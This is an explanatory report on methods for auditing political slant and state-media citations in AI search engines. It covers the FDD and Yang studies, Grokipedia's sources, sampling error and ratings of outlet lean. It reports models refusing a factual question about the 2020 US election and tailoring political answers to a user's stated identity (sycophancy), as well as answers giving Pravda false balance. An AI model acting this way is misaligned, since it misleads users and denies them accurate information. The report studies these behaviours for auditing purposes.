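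The results also depended on how FDD accessed the models. When its researchers used the programming interface instead of the chat website, the share of Gaza questions whose answers cited Al Jazeera fell from 70% to 45%. Citations of Pravda fell to about a fifth of their rate on the website.

#### FDD's explanation and its proposals

Leah Siskind argues in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* that AI systems favor sources based on access rather than credibility. State media are free to read, while many Western newspapers charge readers or block AI crawlers. Her memo cites the public relations firm BuzzStream's finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages.

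Blocked crawlers are a plausible explanation for why AI answers cite state media, but FDD did not test it. If they were the main cause, AI answers should cite state media more often than ordinary search results do, because newspapers generally allow search engines to crawl their sites. NPR found similar rates for both. FDD gives several examples that do fit the explanation. When asked about casualties in Ukraine, for instance, Claude cited Pravda, although no Pravda page was among Google's first 100 results. But these are individual cases, whereas NPR compared the two systematically.

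FDD wants AI companies to keep lists of state-aligned outlets, rank those outlets lower and label them in citations. It also wants the US government to demand evidence about citation patterns from companies that sell it AI systems. Both the 57% figure and these proposals depend on which outlets are classified as state-aligned.

#### Does Al Jazeera belong on the list?

FDD's regional experts classified every source by hand. They counted Al Jazeera as state-aligned because Qatar's government provides most of its funding, members of the ruling family run it, and Freedom House, a US group that assesses political rights, rates Qatar "Not Free". They did not count the BBC, despite its public funding, because it has editorial freedom.

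Editorial freedom is a sensible test, but the memo's judgment that Al Jazeera lacks it is based on the broadcaster's ownership and conditions in Qatar rather than on its articles. That inference is strongest for Gaza, because Qatar is mediating the ceasefire talks, and weaker for Taiwan, where Al Jazeera appeared in answers to 30% of the neutral questions. A reader who distrusts Al Jazeera on Hamas may have no reason to distrust its report of a Chinese naval exercise.

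The figures are lower when Al Jazeera is excluded. Pravda or the Russian state news agency TASS appeared for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine, and the Chinese state newspaper *China Daily* appeared for 20% of questions about Taiwan, both close to ISD's 18%. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu, appeared for 37% of the Gaza questions.

FDD's list also includes China's foreign ministry and several of its embassies. One of the neutral questions was "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?", and a foreign ministry statement is an obvious source for the answer. ISD also counted official channels, so its figure has the same problem. An auditor could separate such cases by recording whether the answer attributes a statement to the government or presents it as fact.

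#### Answers more balanced than their sources

FDD observes that answers are often more balanced than the pages they cite. It considers this dangerous because people who click a link to check an answer may find more extreme material than the answer itself.

In FDD's main example, ChatGPT said that Israel controlled more than 50% of the Gaza Strip. Its citations included an Al Jazeera article with a headline about "no-go zones" covering 70% of Gaza, and a Palestinian site that gave 81% for militarised zones and areas under displacement orders. The example is weaker than FDD suggests, because the three figures measure different things and both 70% and 81% are more than 50%. ChatGPT may have given a cautious figure, or it may have cited pages that do not fully support its claim.

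FDD did not measure bias in the answers because it saw no agreed standard for doing so, so its observation is based on examples. If the observation holds generally, counting state-aligned citations will overstate the slant of the text.

### Conspiracy questions

Tests with conspiracy theories work much like tests with state propaganda. The auditor asks a scripted question that invites the chatbot to confirm a debunked theory, then records whether the chatbot refuses to answer, corrects the claim, supports it, or presents it as one side of a reasonable disagreement. This last response, known as false balance, is easy to overlook because every sentence in the answer may be true.

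False balance was fairly common when chatbots linked to Pravda. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 34 answers linked to Pravda, many of them about secret weapons laboratories. Four used the links to support a false claim. Ten rejected or did not endorse the claim but described "conflicting reports", as though Pravda were as reliable as a news agency. Another ten called the claim unverified, nine associated it with outlets or campaigns that spread disinformation, and only one identified Pravda as such an outlet.

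Web access does not make a chatbot a reliable fact-checker. Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna in which leading models performed poorly even with search and advanced reasoning. They did better when the researchers gave them high-quality evidence. This result is consistent with NPR's because the models had to assign claims the correct truth rating, which is harder than rejecting a well-known conspiracy theory.

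AI search can help when corrections exist but are hard to find. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the Turkish page and used it, while a person searching in English would have found what looked like a data void.

### Grokipedia as a source

AI search engines can also pick up conspiracy theories from a site that looks like a reference work. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's xAI. It launched in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, and many of its articles started as copies of Wikipedia's.

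Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech analysed Grokipedia's sources in *What did Elon change?* (2025). They found 12,522 citations of websites with very low credibility scores. The share of such citations was three times Wikipedia's, but still only 0.03% of Grokipedia's total. Most of the websites that either encyclopedia cites have no credibility score.

DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that about 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, go to sources that Wikipedia's editors have classified as deprecated or otherwise unreliable. Some conservatives regard those classifications as politically biased, so the 6% figure depends partly on contested judgments. The classifications are harder to dispute for the conspiracy site InfoWars, which Grokipedia cited 34 times, and the white nationalist forum Stormfront, which it cited 42 times.

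Grokipedia's ordinary sources also differ from Wikipedia's. In the sample that *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) analysed, 9.9% of Grokipedia's citations were to academic works, compared with 26.7% of Wikipedia's, and 6.6% were to user-generated content, compared with 1.4%. Grokipedia also relied more on think tanks and advocacy organisations, which matters for political questions because many of them exist to promote a position.

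AI search engines rarely cite Grokipedia. Early in 2026, the marketing firm Profound estimated that it accounted for 0.01–0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, according to Storyboard18. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* reports 70 times as many AI citations for Wikipedia as for Grokipedia. The search marketing company Stan Ventures estimated that mentions of Grokipedia in Google's AI summaries peaked at about 1,000 a day on 10 January and fell to 132 a day by 1 April. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* quotes an analyst who saw the site decline in ChatGPT too, starting when it lost visibility in Google.

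An average across all questions does not show which subjects prompt these citations. Dataconomy reports that GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times when The Guardian asked it more than a dozen questions. It did not cite the site on the January 6 attack on the US Capitol or on HIV/AIDS, where journalists had already publicised Grokipedia's errors. The citations appeared on more obscure subjects, much as Copilot linked to Pravda on Armenia but not on Ukraine.

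AI search engines may favor Grokipedia on such subjects because it covers them in detail. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, found that its AI was good at finding facts in obscure parts of the internet. If some of those facts are wrong, there may be few other pages to correct them.

Some Grokipedia pages are also out of date. The site stopped updating in April 2026, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026), and by summer its SpaceX page still did not mention the company's June stock market listing. Grok has since resumed reviewing articles, starting with pages such as those on Barack Obama and Musk, as Monakhova reported in *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

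When the Guardian asked about the historian Sir Richard Evans, ChatGPT used Grokipedia as a source for claims about him that the newspaper had already debunked. An unusual factual error like this is easier to trace than a political slant. If the error appears only on Grokipedia, and the model does not make it without searching, it almost certainly came from there.

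## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

The conclusions an audit can support depend on its questions, as the NewsGuard and ISD tests showed. An auditor should therefore write down the claim first and then choose questions that can test it.

### Fixing the claim

"ChatGPT is biased" is too vague to test. A testable claim for Harlow Bay would specify the product, questions, place, dates and outcome: "In the two weeks before the vote, when people in the city ask ChatGPT's free website neutral questions about Measure 7, more of its answers favour the 'no' side than the 'yes' side." This claim doesn't mention a cause, so the audit could confirm it without showing that the slant came from the sources.

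The auditor should publish the claim, the questions and the scoring rules before collecting any answers. Otherwise the auditor could easily keep the topics on which the engine did badly and drop the rest, even without meaning to.

### Where the questions come from

| Source of questions | What the audit can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of real conversations | How often slant occurs in what those users asked | The users may be unusual, and few will have asked about a local vote |
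| Search suggestions and trending searches | How often slant occurs in popular searches | Most are short keywords, and few concern politics |
| A grid of topics or candidates | How answers differ between topics, candidates or wordings | It doesn't show how often users ask such questions |

Yang's study used real conversations from AI Search Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches through Google in March and April 2026. More than half were about sports. Only 2,166 were about politics, and those produced 162 AI summaries. A list of trending searches therefore has to be very long to support conclusions about politics.

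An auditor can produce as many political questions as needed by repeating one question across a grid of races and dates. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races, daily for the 18 days before the midterms, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Because only the race changed in the question, they could compare races and models directly. But their results may depend on that one question. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%, and a question about housing policy would presumably have led to different searches.

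Questions the auditor invents should resemble what people type. For *Zwischen Suchmaschine und Gesprächspartner* (2026), the German media regulator Landesanstalt für Medien NRW asked 2,009 chatbot users to look up political information. When they chose their own topic, 59% of their first prompts were full questions and 27% were just keywords. Only 0.4% of prompts gave the chatbot a role, such as an expert in climate policy, so an audit full of elaborate prompts would test something hardly anyone does.

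The German study also found that chatbots often answer without searching. They searched the web for 67% of first prompts when users chose the topic, but for 38% when the researchers set it with a fictional headline. For follow-up questions, the rates fell to 47% and 24%. An answer written without a search can't inherit slant from retrieved pages. An auditor who forces the chatbot to search, or who adds "Cite your sources" to every prompt as FDD did, may therefore find more inherited slant than users would see.

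### Neutral and slanted versions

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that many audits use a single prompt, even though a model's measured lean changes with topic, wording and framing. An auditor can measure this by writing three versions of each question. For Measure 7 they might be:

- **Neutral:** "What will happen if Measure 7 passes?"
- **Left-worded:** "How will Measure 7 protect tenants from greedy landlords?"
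- **Right-worded:** "How will Measure 7 discourage people from building homes?"

Answers to the neutral version show whether the engine favours a side when the user has not taken one. Answers to the left-worded and right-worded versions show how far it follows the user. If the first favours the cap and the second opposes it equally strongly, the engine is probably following the user. If both favour the cap, the engine has a slant of its own, whether from its sources or its training.

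Hertweck's *Restricted (Over)view* describes a large audit of this kind by AlgorithmWatch CH, a Swiss non-profit, and the University of Zurich. The audit concerned a proposal to cap Switzerland's population at 10 million, which voters rejected in June 2026. The team combined each of 57 search terms in five languages with eight endings, including "pro", "con", "how to vote?" and no ending at all. They ran the resulting 456 searches on Google and Bing from Zurich and Bern twice a day for about nine weeks.

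Even the neutral terms required judgement. Supporters called the proposal the "sustainability initiative", which was also part of its official name. Opponents called it both the "chaos initiative" and the "termination initiative", so the searches contained more of their language. The team left the "termination" searches out of its main analysis to restore the balance. Making this choice after collecting the data was risky, but the team explained its reasons and let readers change the filters on a public dashboard.

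#### How wording changes the pages

In *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) measured how a question's political wording affects retrieval. They used GPT-5-mini to write 3,723 pairs of questions. Each pair covered the same aspect of the same news story, with one question worded to lean left and the other to lean right. For example, one question asked whether raising the minimum wage was a fair way to reduce inequality, and its partner asked whether raising it would distribute job losses unfairly.

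Six retrieval systems then searched about 17,000 news articles, with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning articles on each story. All six returned more articles from the questioner's own side. The researchers scored the top ten results from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), and the scores for the two versions of a question differed by 0.023 to 0.045 on average. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one changes the score by 0.2, so the average difference equals one such replacement in every four to nine searches.

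The effect is small, and part of it may be reasonable, because a question about job losses should bring up articles about job losses, which may be more common in right-leaning outlets. Tang and colleagues found a similar tendency with 2,552 real questions from Reddit, although differences in vocabulary could explain it for some of the systems.

The questions only implied the user's politics, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a user writes "I'm a conservative". It also tested retrieval systems on their own, whereas a commercial AI search engine usually rewrites the question before searching, which could remove or add to the political wording.

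### How the auditor can influence the answer

Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, which is called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that political audits partly measure a model's agreement with the researcher it assumes is asking.

In April 2026, the researchers gave six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three political questionnaires and collected 30,990 responses. Their main test used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. They asked each question with no introduction, and again with an introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Then they checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. In a follow-up with 30 of the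 questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Stated identity | Answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) | Model thought the person wanted the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction lowered the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the study's main measure of distance, it moved the answers eight times as far as the progressive introduction did. Some of this difference is probably because the models already leaned left and had little room to move further left.

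Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models who had probably written a prompt that didn't identify its writer. In 94% of 353 responses, the answer was a researcher, pollster or academic. They suggest that models may expect such a person to want left-leaning answers, which could account for part of the lean that audits find.

There is strong evidence that stating a party changes the answers, but weaker evidence that the usual left lean comes from presuming the person asking is an academic. Describing the person as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved the answers by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative introduction. If the left lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a presumed academic, the retiree should have received noticeably more conservative answers. As the authors acknowledge, the conservative introduction may also have worked partly as an instruction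 to give a conservative view.

The experiment used multiple-choice questionnaires rather than AI search, so the effect on cited answers could be larger or smaller. An auditor can measure the effect by leaving identity out of the main questions and adding a smaller set that varies only the user's stated identity. If the answers differ but the retrieved pages are the same, sycophancy is a more likely cause than the sources.

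### Languages, places and dates

An audit's conclusions apply only to the languages and places it covers. In October 2026, the chatbot built into Google Search declined to tell users in the United States who won the 2020 election, according to *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* (Molloy, 2026). Google's separate Gemini app named the winner when a journalist asked. The chatbot in Search also named the winner for journalists who connected through Taiwan, Russia, France or Canada, so an audit run only from those places would have missed the refusal.

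Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, show how to vary location systematically. Before the 2024 European and US elections, they ran automated browsers through home internet connections in five European countries and 15 US counties. All the browsers entered each query at the same time, so breaking news could not create differences between places. For European chatbot users, they also varied the language and found that refusal rates differed substantially between countries.

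Someone who speaks the language should check each translation. The Swiss team had native speakers for German, French and Italian but used Claude to translate its Romansh searches. Hertweck says no native speaker verified them. A difference between Romansh and German results could therefore come from awkward wording in the translation.

Results can also change from one day to the next. In the study by Xu and colleagues, Google showed AI summaries for 13.7% of searches overall but for 32.1% on 2 April, when NASA launched Artemis II. Companies also update their models without announcing it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so the same model name may refer to different systems in September and October. Collecting answers over several weeks makes such changes visible. If the auditor tells the company about failures before collection ends, later answers may reflect a targeted fix.

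### Consumer product or programming interface

A programming interface lets the auditor send thousands of questions cheaply and often returns the search results as structured data. But voters use the website or app, which can behave differently, as FDD's results for Al Jazeera showed.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that neither ChatGPT's nor Gemini's programming interface reproduced the sources shown in the consumer version. The two versions also differed in model configuration, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface. Whatever the cause, an auditor making claims about what users see has to collect answers from the consumer version.

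The programming interface is more useful than the consumer product for studying how an answer was produced. ChatGPT's interface lists both the pages its search returned and the ones it cited. Gemini's lists only the sources associated with the answer, so an auditor can't tell which other pages it found. A sensible plan is to collect the main sample from the consumer product, ask some of the same questions through the programming interface, and report how closely the results agree.

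Consumer products complicate an audit further because they can adapt to the user. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which personalisation made ChatGPT and Gemini answer identical prompts differently in real users' sessions than through the programming interface. Auditors can remove this influence by using fresh accounts with memory switched off, or a new browser for every search, but the results then describe a new user's experience rather than that of someone with years of political conversations.

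Automated collection can change what the product shows. At the start of the Swiss audit, Bing returned AI summaries for about 80% of searches, but within days the rate fell to almost zero. Some results were in Chinese or Arabic and had no connection to the search. Hertweck suspects that Microsoft had detected the automated searches. Without those unrelated results, the team might have concluded that Bing had stopped showing summaries about the vote. Running some searches by hand every few days is an easy way to detect such changes.

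### What to save

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact question, time, place, language, product and model name | To repeat the test and detect later changes |
| Complete answer and raw web page | To recover anything the collection program missed |
| The engine's search queries | To see whether the engine added political terms |
| All retrieved pages, in order | To see what the model could have used but left out |
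| Dated copy of each cited page | To check claims even if the publisher later edits or deletes the page |
| Ordinary search results for the same question | To provide a baseline for the source mix |

Saving the raw pages was essential in Switzerland. Google changed the layout of its results about five times, and after each change the collection program recorded some AI summaries as having no citations. The team looked for summaries with zero citations, found the new layout in the saved pages and extracted the missing links.

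The engine's search queries and the pages it retrieves are harder to get from a consumer product, which usually shows only the answer and its links. Jiang and colleagues recovered some of them from the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser. Where this isn't possible, an auditor can still report which sources the engine cited, but can't tell whether it chose them from a balanced set of pages.

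Auditors should save cited pages on the same day they collect the answers. Xu and colleagues captured more than 99% of the pages they tried to save, though they could save only the visible part of 262 paywalled pages. They did not try to save social media pages, which are difficult to collect automatically. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone accounted for about 13% of all citations, so a similar audit of a campaign that relies on video would miss a good deal of evidence.

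Each question also needs to be run several times, because Chen and Koudas found that AI search queries hardly overlapped from one run to the next. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually chose the same multiple-choice answer when asked again, but AI search answers may not be as stable.

### Missing summaries and refusals

Google shows an AI summary for only some searches and doesn't publish its rules for choosing which ones. Studies that recorded whether a summary appeared found very different rates.

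| Study | Searches | Share with an AI summary |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending political searches, US, March–April 2026 | 7.5% |
| ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) | Political and news searches, Australia, April–June 2025 | Nearly half |
| Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* (2026) | Searches about the 10 million initiative, Switzerland, April–June 2026 | 43% |
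| Reuter (2026), in *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* | Questions about parties and candidates, Germany, July 2026 | 40–50% |

Much of the gap may come from how people phrase their searches. Xu and colleagues found that 64.7% of searches worded as questions produced a summary, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Longer searches also produced summaries more often. But many of the Swiss searches were keywords too, so Google may also treat countries or topics differently.

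Some of the differences are clearly political. AlgorithmWatch ran nearly 4,500 searches for the German audit and found that questions about opinion polls never produced a summary. Reuter reports that Google also showed far fewer summaries about the election in Saxony-Anhalt than about those in Berlin and Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. In the Australian study, Shir Weinbrand of Queensland University of Technology analysed more than 17,000 results pages. Google sometimes displayed a message that no AI summary was available, most often for searches about politicians and sensitive topics. Users can't tell from the message whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or chose not to answer.

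An audit that discards searches that return no cited answer can miss a political difference. Suppose Google shows a summary for 60 of 100 searches that favour Measure 7 and for 20 of 100 that oppose it. Even if every summary is balanced, searches that favour the measure get one three times as often. The auditor should therefore record whether the engine answered with citations, answered without searching, refused, or showed no summary, and should record technical failures separately.

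The rate of slant also depends on whether it is calculated per summary, which measures the quality of the summaries, or per search, which measures how often a search leads to a slanted one. If 25% of the 162 political summaries that Xu and colleagues collected had favoured one side, less than 2% of political searches would have led to a slanted summary.

### Sampling error

NewsGuard's midterm audit found a partisan lookalike site in 81 of 168 answers, or 48.2%. A different set of similar questions would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* from *n* independent answers is

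*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With *p* = 0.482 and *n* = 168, the margin is 7.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 41% to 56%.

This interval is too narrow if seven chatbots answered the same 24 questions. When few newspapers cover a race, several chatbots are likely to cite the same lookalike site, so the seventh answer adds less information than the first. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of answers by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 6 × 0.3 = 2.8. The 168 answers then carry as much information as about 60 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 36% to 61%.

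The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and an auditor with the individual answers can estimate the actual value. If all seven chatbots always agreed, the sample would be equivalent to just 24 independent answers, and the interval would run from about 28% to 68%. Questions about the same lookalike site may also produce similar answers, which would widen the interval further.

Correlation has the opposite effect on comparisons between chatbots. ChatGPT cited a lookalike site in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7, a difference of 42 percentage points. If their answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 16 to 67 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it narrows to about 20 to 63, because both chatbots faced the same easy and difficult questions. However, ChatGPT and Grok had the highest and lowest of seven results, and comparing the extremes tends to exaggerate the gap.

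Adding new questions usually improves an overall estimate more than repeating the same ones. If an auditor asks one chatbot 24 questions ten times each, and repeated answers correlate at 0.8, the 240 answers give only about as much information as 29 independent ones. Now suppose seven chatbots each answer every question once, and their answers to the same question correlate at 0.3. The auditor would need about 154 questions to estimate a share near 50% to within five points.

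Which clusters matter depends on the claim. Miyazaki and Thompson covered all 35 Senate races, so they don't need to allow for the choice of races when describing the 2026 Senate elections. To generalise to other elections, they would have to treat the 35 races as a sample. In that case, with about 450 answers per race, a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same race would make the 15,750 answers as informative as about 343 independent ones.

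An auditor can also calculate the interval without choosing a value for *ρ*. Tang and colleagues used the cluster bootstrap, which treats all the questions based on one news article as a group. For a chatbot audit, a program would draw questions at random, allowing repeats, and keep every chatbot's answer to each question it drew. It would then recalculate the share and repeat both steps several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting shares gives the interval.

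## Measuring the political lean of the cited sources

The political lean of the cited sources is the easiest thing to measure once an auditor has saved the answers. AI search engines cite thousands of websites, so most auditors look up a rating of each website's lean instead of reading its pages. Whether they report a bias can depend on which ratings they use and what they compare the result with.

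### Ways to rate an outlet

Audience ratings score an outlet by the politics of the people who read or share it. Yang used DomainDemo, a dataset covering more than 129,000 websites. Its creators matched over 1.5 million Twitter users to voter registration records. A website that mostly Democrats share scores close to −1, and one that mostly Republicans share scores close to +1. Nobody has to judge the content, but this also means the score can mislead. If Democrats eagerly share a newspaper's accurate investigation of a Republican governor, the newspaper's score moves toward −1.

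Expert ratings are based on an outlet's content. AllSides, an American company, uses panels of reviewers with different politics. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) scores outlets from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Positions on economic policy and social values count for 35% each, and news-reporting balance and editorial bias for 15% each, as Aral, Li and Zuo explain in *The Rise of AI Search* (2026). Someone at MBFC has to decide what an outlet's positions are, and *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) objects that researchers who rely on the ratings rarely acknowledge how much interpretation goes into them.

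Reliability ratings, such as NewsGuard's, measure accuracy and sourcing. They are a poor substitute for a political rating, because a partisan outlet can get its facts right. They can also contradict each other. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) compared the outlets that three models surfaced with those in Google News. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outlets were slightly less factual than Google News's according to Media Bias/Fact Check, but more reliable according to the list that Wikipedia's editors keep.

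### Rating the page instead of the outlet

An outlet rating treats every page on a website alike, although a newspaper may print a neutral report and an angry opinion piece on the same day. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) asked experts to flag unsuitable sources in AI answers about Iceland's relationship with the EU. Vísir, a mainstream news site, received eight flags. Every Vísir page that an expert called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public.

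In *Bias or Balance?*, Schultheiß, Niemann and Lewandowski (2026) rated individual pages from ordinary search results, a method that would work equally well for AI citations. Before the 2024 European election, they wrote search queries for the 38 political statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that compares users' views with party programmes. They collected the top ten results from Google and Bing, and five students judged whether each page supported the statement, opposed it or was neutral.

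| Majority judgement | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 51% | 46% |
| Agrees with the statement | 21% | 36% |
| Disagrees with the statement | 13% | 5% |

The students' votes tied on the remaining pages. Many of the pages that took a side came from public authorities, which an audit of news outlets would leave out. Bing returned 81 agreeing pages from public authorities, 55 of them from the EU's website. One reported that members of the European Parliament wanted a right to abortion in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The students judged only 44% of the journalistic pages on Google and 54% of those on Bing to be neutral.

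Some statements favour the left and others the right, so agreement with a statement does not by itself show a political lean. The researchers therefore entered the majority position for each statement into the Wahl-O-Mat, as if the search engine were a voter. Google's results matched 57% of the Social Democrats' programme, 54% of the Greens', and 47% each of the Christian Democrats' and the far-right AfD's. The best match, at 92%, was a single-issue party for research into ageing, which had answered "neutral" to everything. The results were therefore mostly neutral, and modestly closer to the left-leaning parties than to the right-leaning ones.

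Rating pages is laborious, and raters often disagree. The students' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.158, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Different students rated the Google and Bing pages, so some of the difference between the search engines may come from the raters. An auditor could reduce both problems by giving the raters written guidelines and having the same people rate both sets of pages.

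### Yang's count of 366,087 citations

The best-known measurement of source lean in AI search uses outlet ratings. Yang analysed about 24,000 conversations from AI Search Arena, where users can vote for the better of two answers. The data run from March to May 2025 and cover 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, including Sonar and the search versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The answers contained 366,087 citations of 83,533 websites. Of these citations, 32,865, or 9%, were to news outlets. The share was about a fifth for OpenAI's models and less than a tenth for the other two companies' models. Yang counted a news outlet as left-leaning if its audience score was below −0.33, as right-leaning if it was above +0.33, and as centre otherwise.

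| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |

Yang's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, probably by mistake. As printed, Google's three shares add up to 102.3% and Perplexity's to 97.6%, but swapping the two centre shares brings both totals to about 100%.

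Users showed no clear preference for left- or right-leaning sources. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the lean nor the quality of the outlets had a statistically significant association with the choice. Users did tend to prefer longer answers. They may still care about source lean. If left-wing users slightly preferred left-leaning sources and right-wing users slightly preferred right-leaning ones, the two effects could cancel out. Most of the questions also gave users little reason to care about an outlet's politics.

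### Is it a "pronounced liberal bias"?

Yang concludes that the news citations have a pronounced liberal bias. OpenAI's models cited left-leaning outlets about 48 times as often as right-leaning ones, Google's 33 times and Perplexity's 20 times. Adjusting for the country, the type of question and several other factors didn't remove the gap. But most citations went to centrist outlets, and calling the pattern a bias requires assumptions about where the centre lies and what a fair mix would be.

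#### Where the centre lies

Yang's scale places the New York Times, CNN and the Guardian in the centre. Many American readers would call at least one of them left-leaning, an objection that suggests Yang understated the lean. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* quotes an older classification by Bovet and Makse that puts the New York Times on the left, CNN in the centre and the Wall Street Journal on the right, whereas Yang's scale places all three in the centre.

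Small changes to a cut-off can have the same effect. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) used MBFC scores and counted outlets below −3.5 as left-leaning. This included NBC News, which scored −3.6. With a cut-off of −4, it would have been centre, as it is on Yang's scale. DomainDemo's creators found that their scores agree closely with those of AllSides and MBFC, but two scales can rank outlets in nearly the same order and still have different cut-offs.

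The choice matters most when an engine relies heavily on a few outlets. The Associated Press supplied 12.2% of the OpenAI models' news citations. If a scale placed it just left of the cut-off instead of just right, the left-leaning share of those citations would rise from 14.5% to 26.7%, even though the models cited the same sources. Reporting the average score alongside the three categories would show whether a result depends on which side of a cut-off one outlet falls.

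American audience scores are also questionable for foreign outlets. Yang's left-leaning sources include the Spanish newspaper El País, France's Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC, which together account for 3.9 of OpenAI's 14.5 percentage points. RBC's score is based on the Americans who share its links on Twitter, so it is weak evidence of the site's place in Russian politics.

#### What the questions were about

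Most of the questions in AI Search Arena were not political and covered topics such as AI models, share prices, diets, sports and fights between fictional characters. Eight of the 20 outlets that Google's models cited most cover technology, health, films or comics. All eight count as centre, and together they supplied 10.5% of the models' news citations. An auditor can't learn how an engine handles abortion from an answer about headphones that cites TechRadar.

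Yang expected questions about the news to draw more partisan sources but found no significant association. Yang takes this as a sign that the pattern comes from the AI systems rather than the questions. The result might also mean that the topic label was too broad, since "latest news" can include a football result. An audit limited to political questions could find a stronger or weaker lean.

#### What the engine could have cited

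Yang's figures don't show how much reporting was available from each side. Damião and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they counted party mentions in answers to neutral questions, and noted that the expected frequencies are not obvious. An auditor could use equal shares for left and right as the standard, or the outlets' share of the national audience, or the mix in ordinary search results.

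Which sources an AI search engine cites depends partly on what is available, as it did with the lookalike sites in NewsGuard's audit. It would therefore be fairer to compare the cited sources with the reporting of similar quality that was available on each question. That requires a quality rating that both sides accept, and conservatives dispute some of the existing ones.

Yang's data show that these models cited hardly any right-leaning outlets in the spring of 2025, but not whether the models should have cited more or whether political questions produced the same pattern.

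### Comparisons with a baseline

Audits that compare AI search with ordinary search give a different impression. Minici and colleagues used Google News as their baseline. Each day from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. They rated the outlets with MBFC.

GPT-4o-Mini and Claude listed outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini listed outlets slightly further to the left. The New York Times and the Guardian were more prominent in Google News than in the models' lists. Claude gave more space to official and campaigning organisations, such as the White House and the American Civil Liberties Union.

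This result is compatible with Yang's, although the two studies collected data in the same spring. Earlier audits found that Google's own news results lean left, so a model can cite further to the right than Google News and still cite more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets. Minici and colleagues also asked for lists of articles, so their results may not apply to the sources a model cites when it answers a question.

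Yang describes a similar comparison by Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025), who ran more than 80,000 queries covering 11 countries with elections. Their tool, which combined GPT-4o with a news search service, returned slightly less left-leaning sources than Google News did, but more low-quality material.

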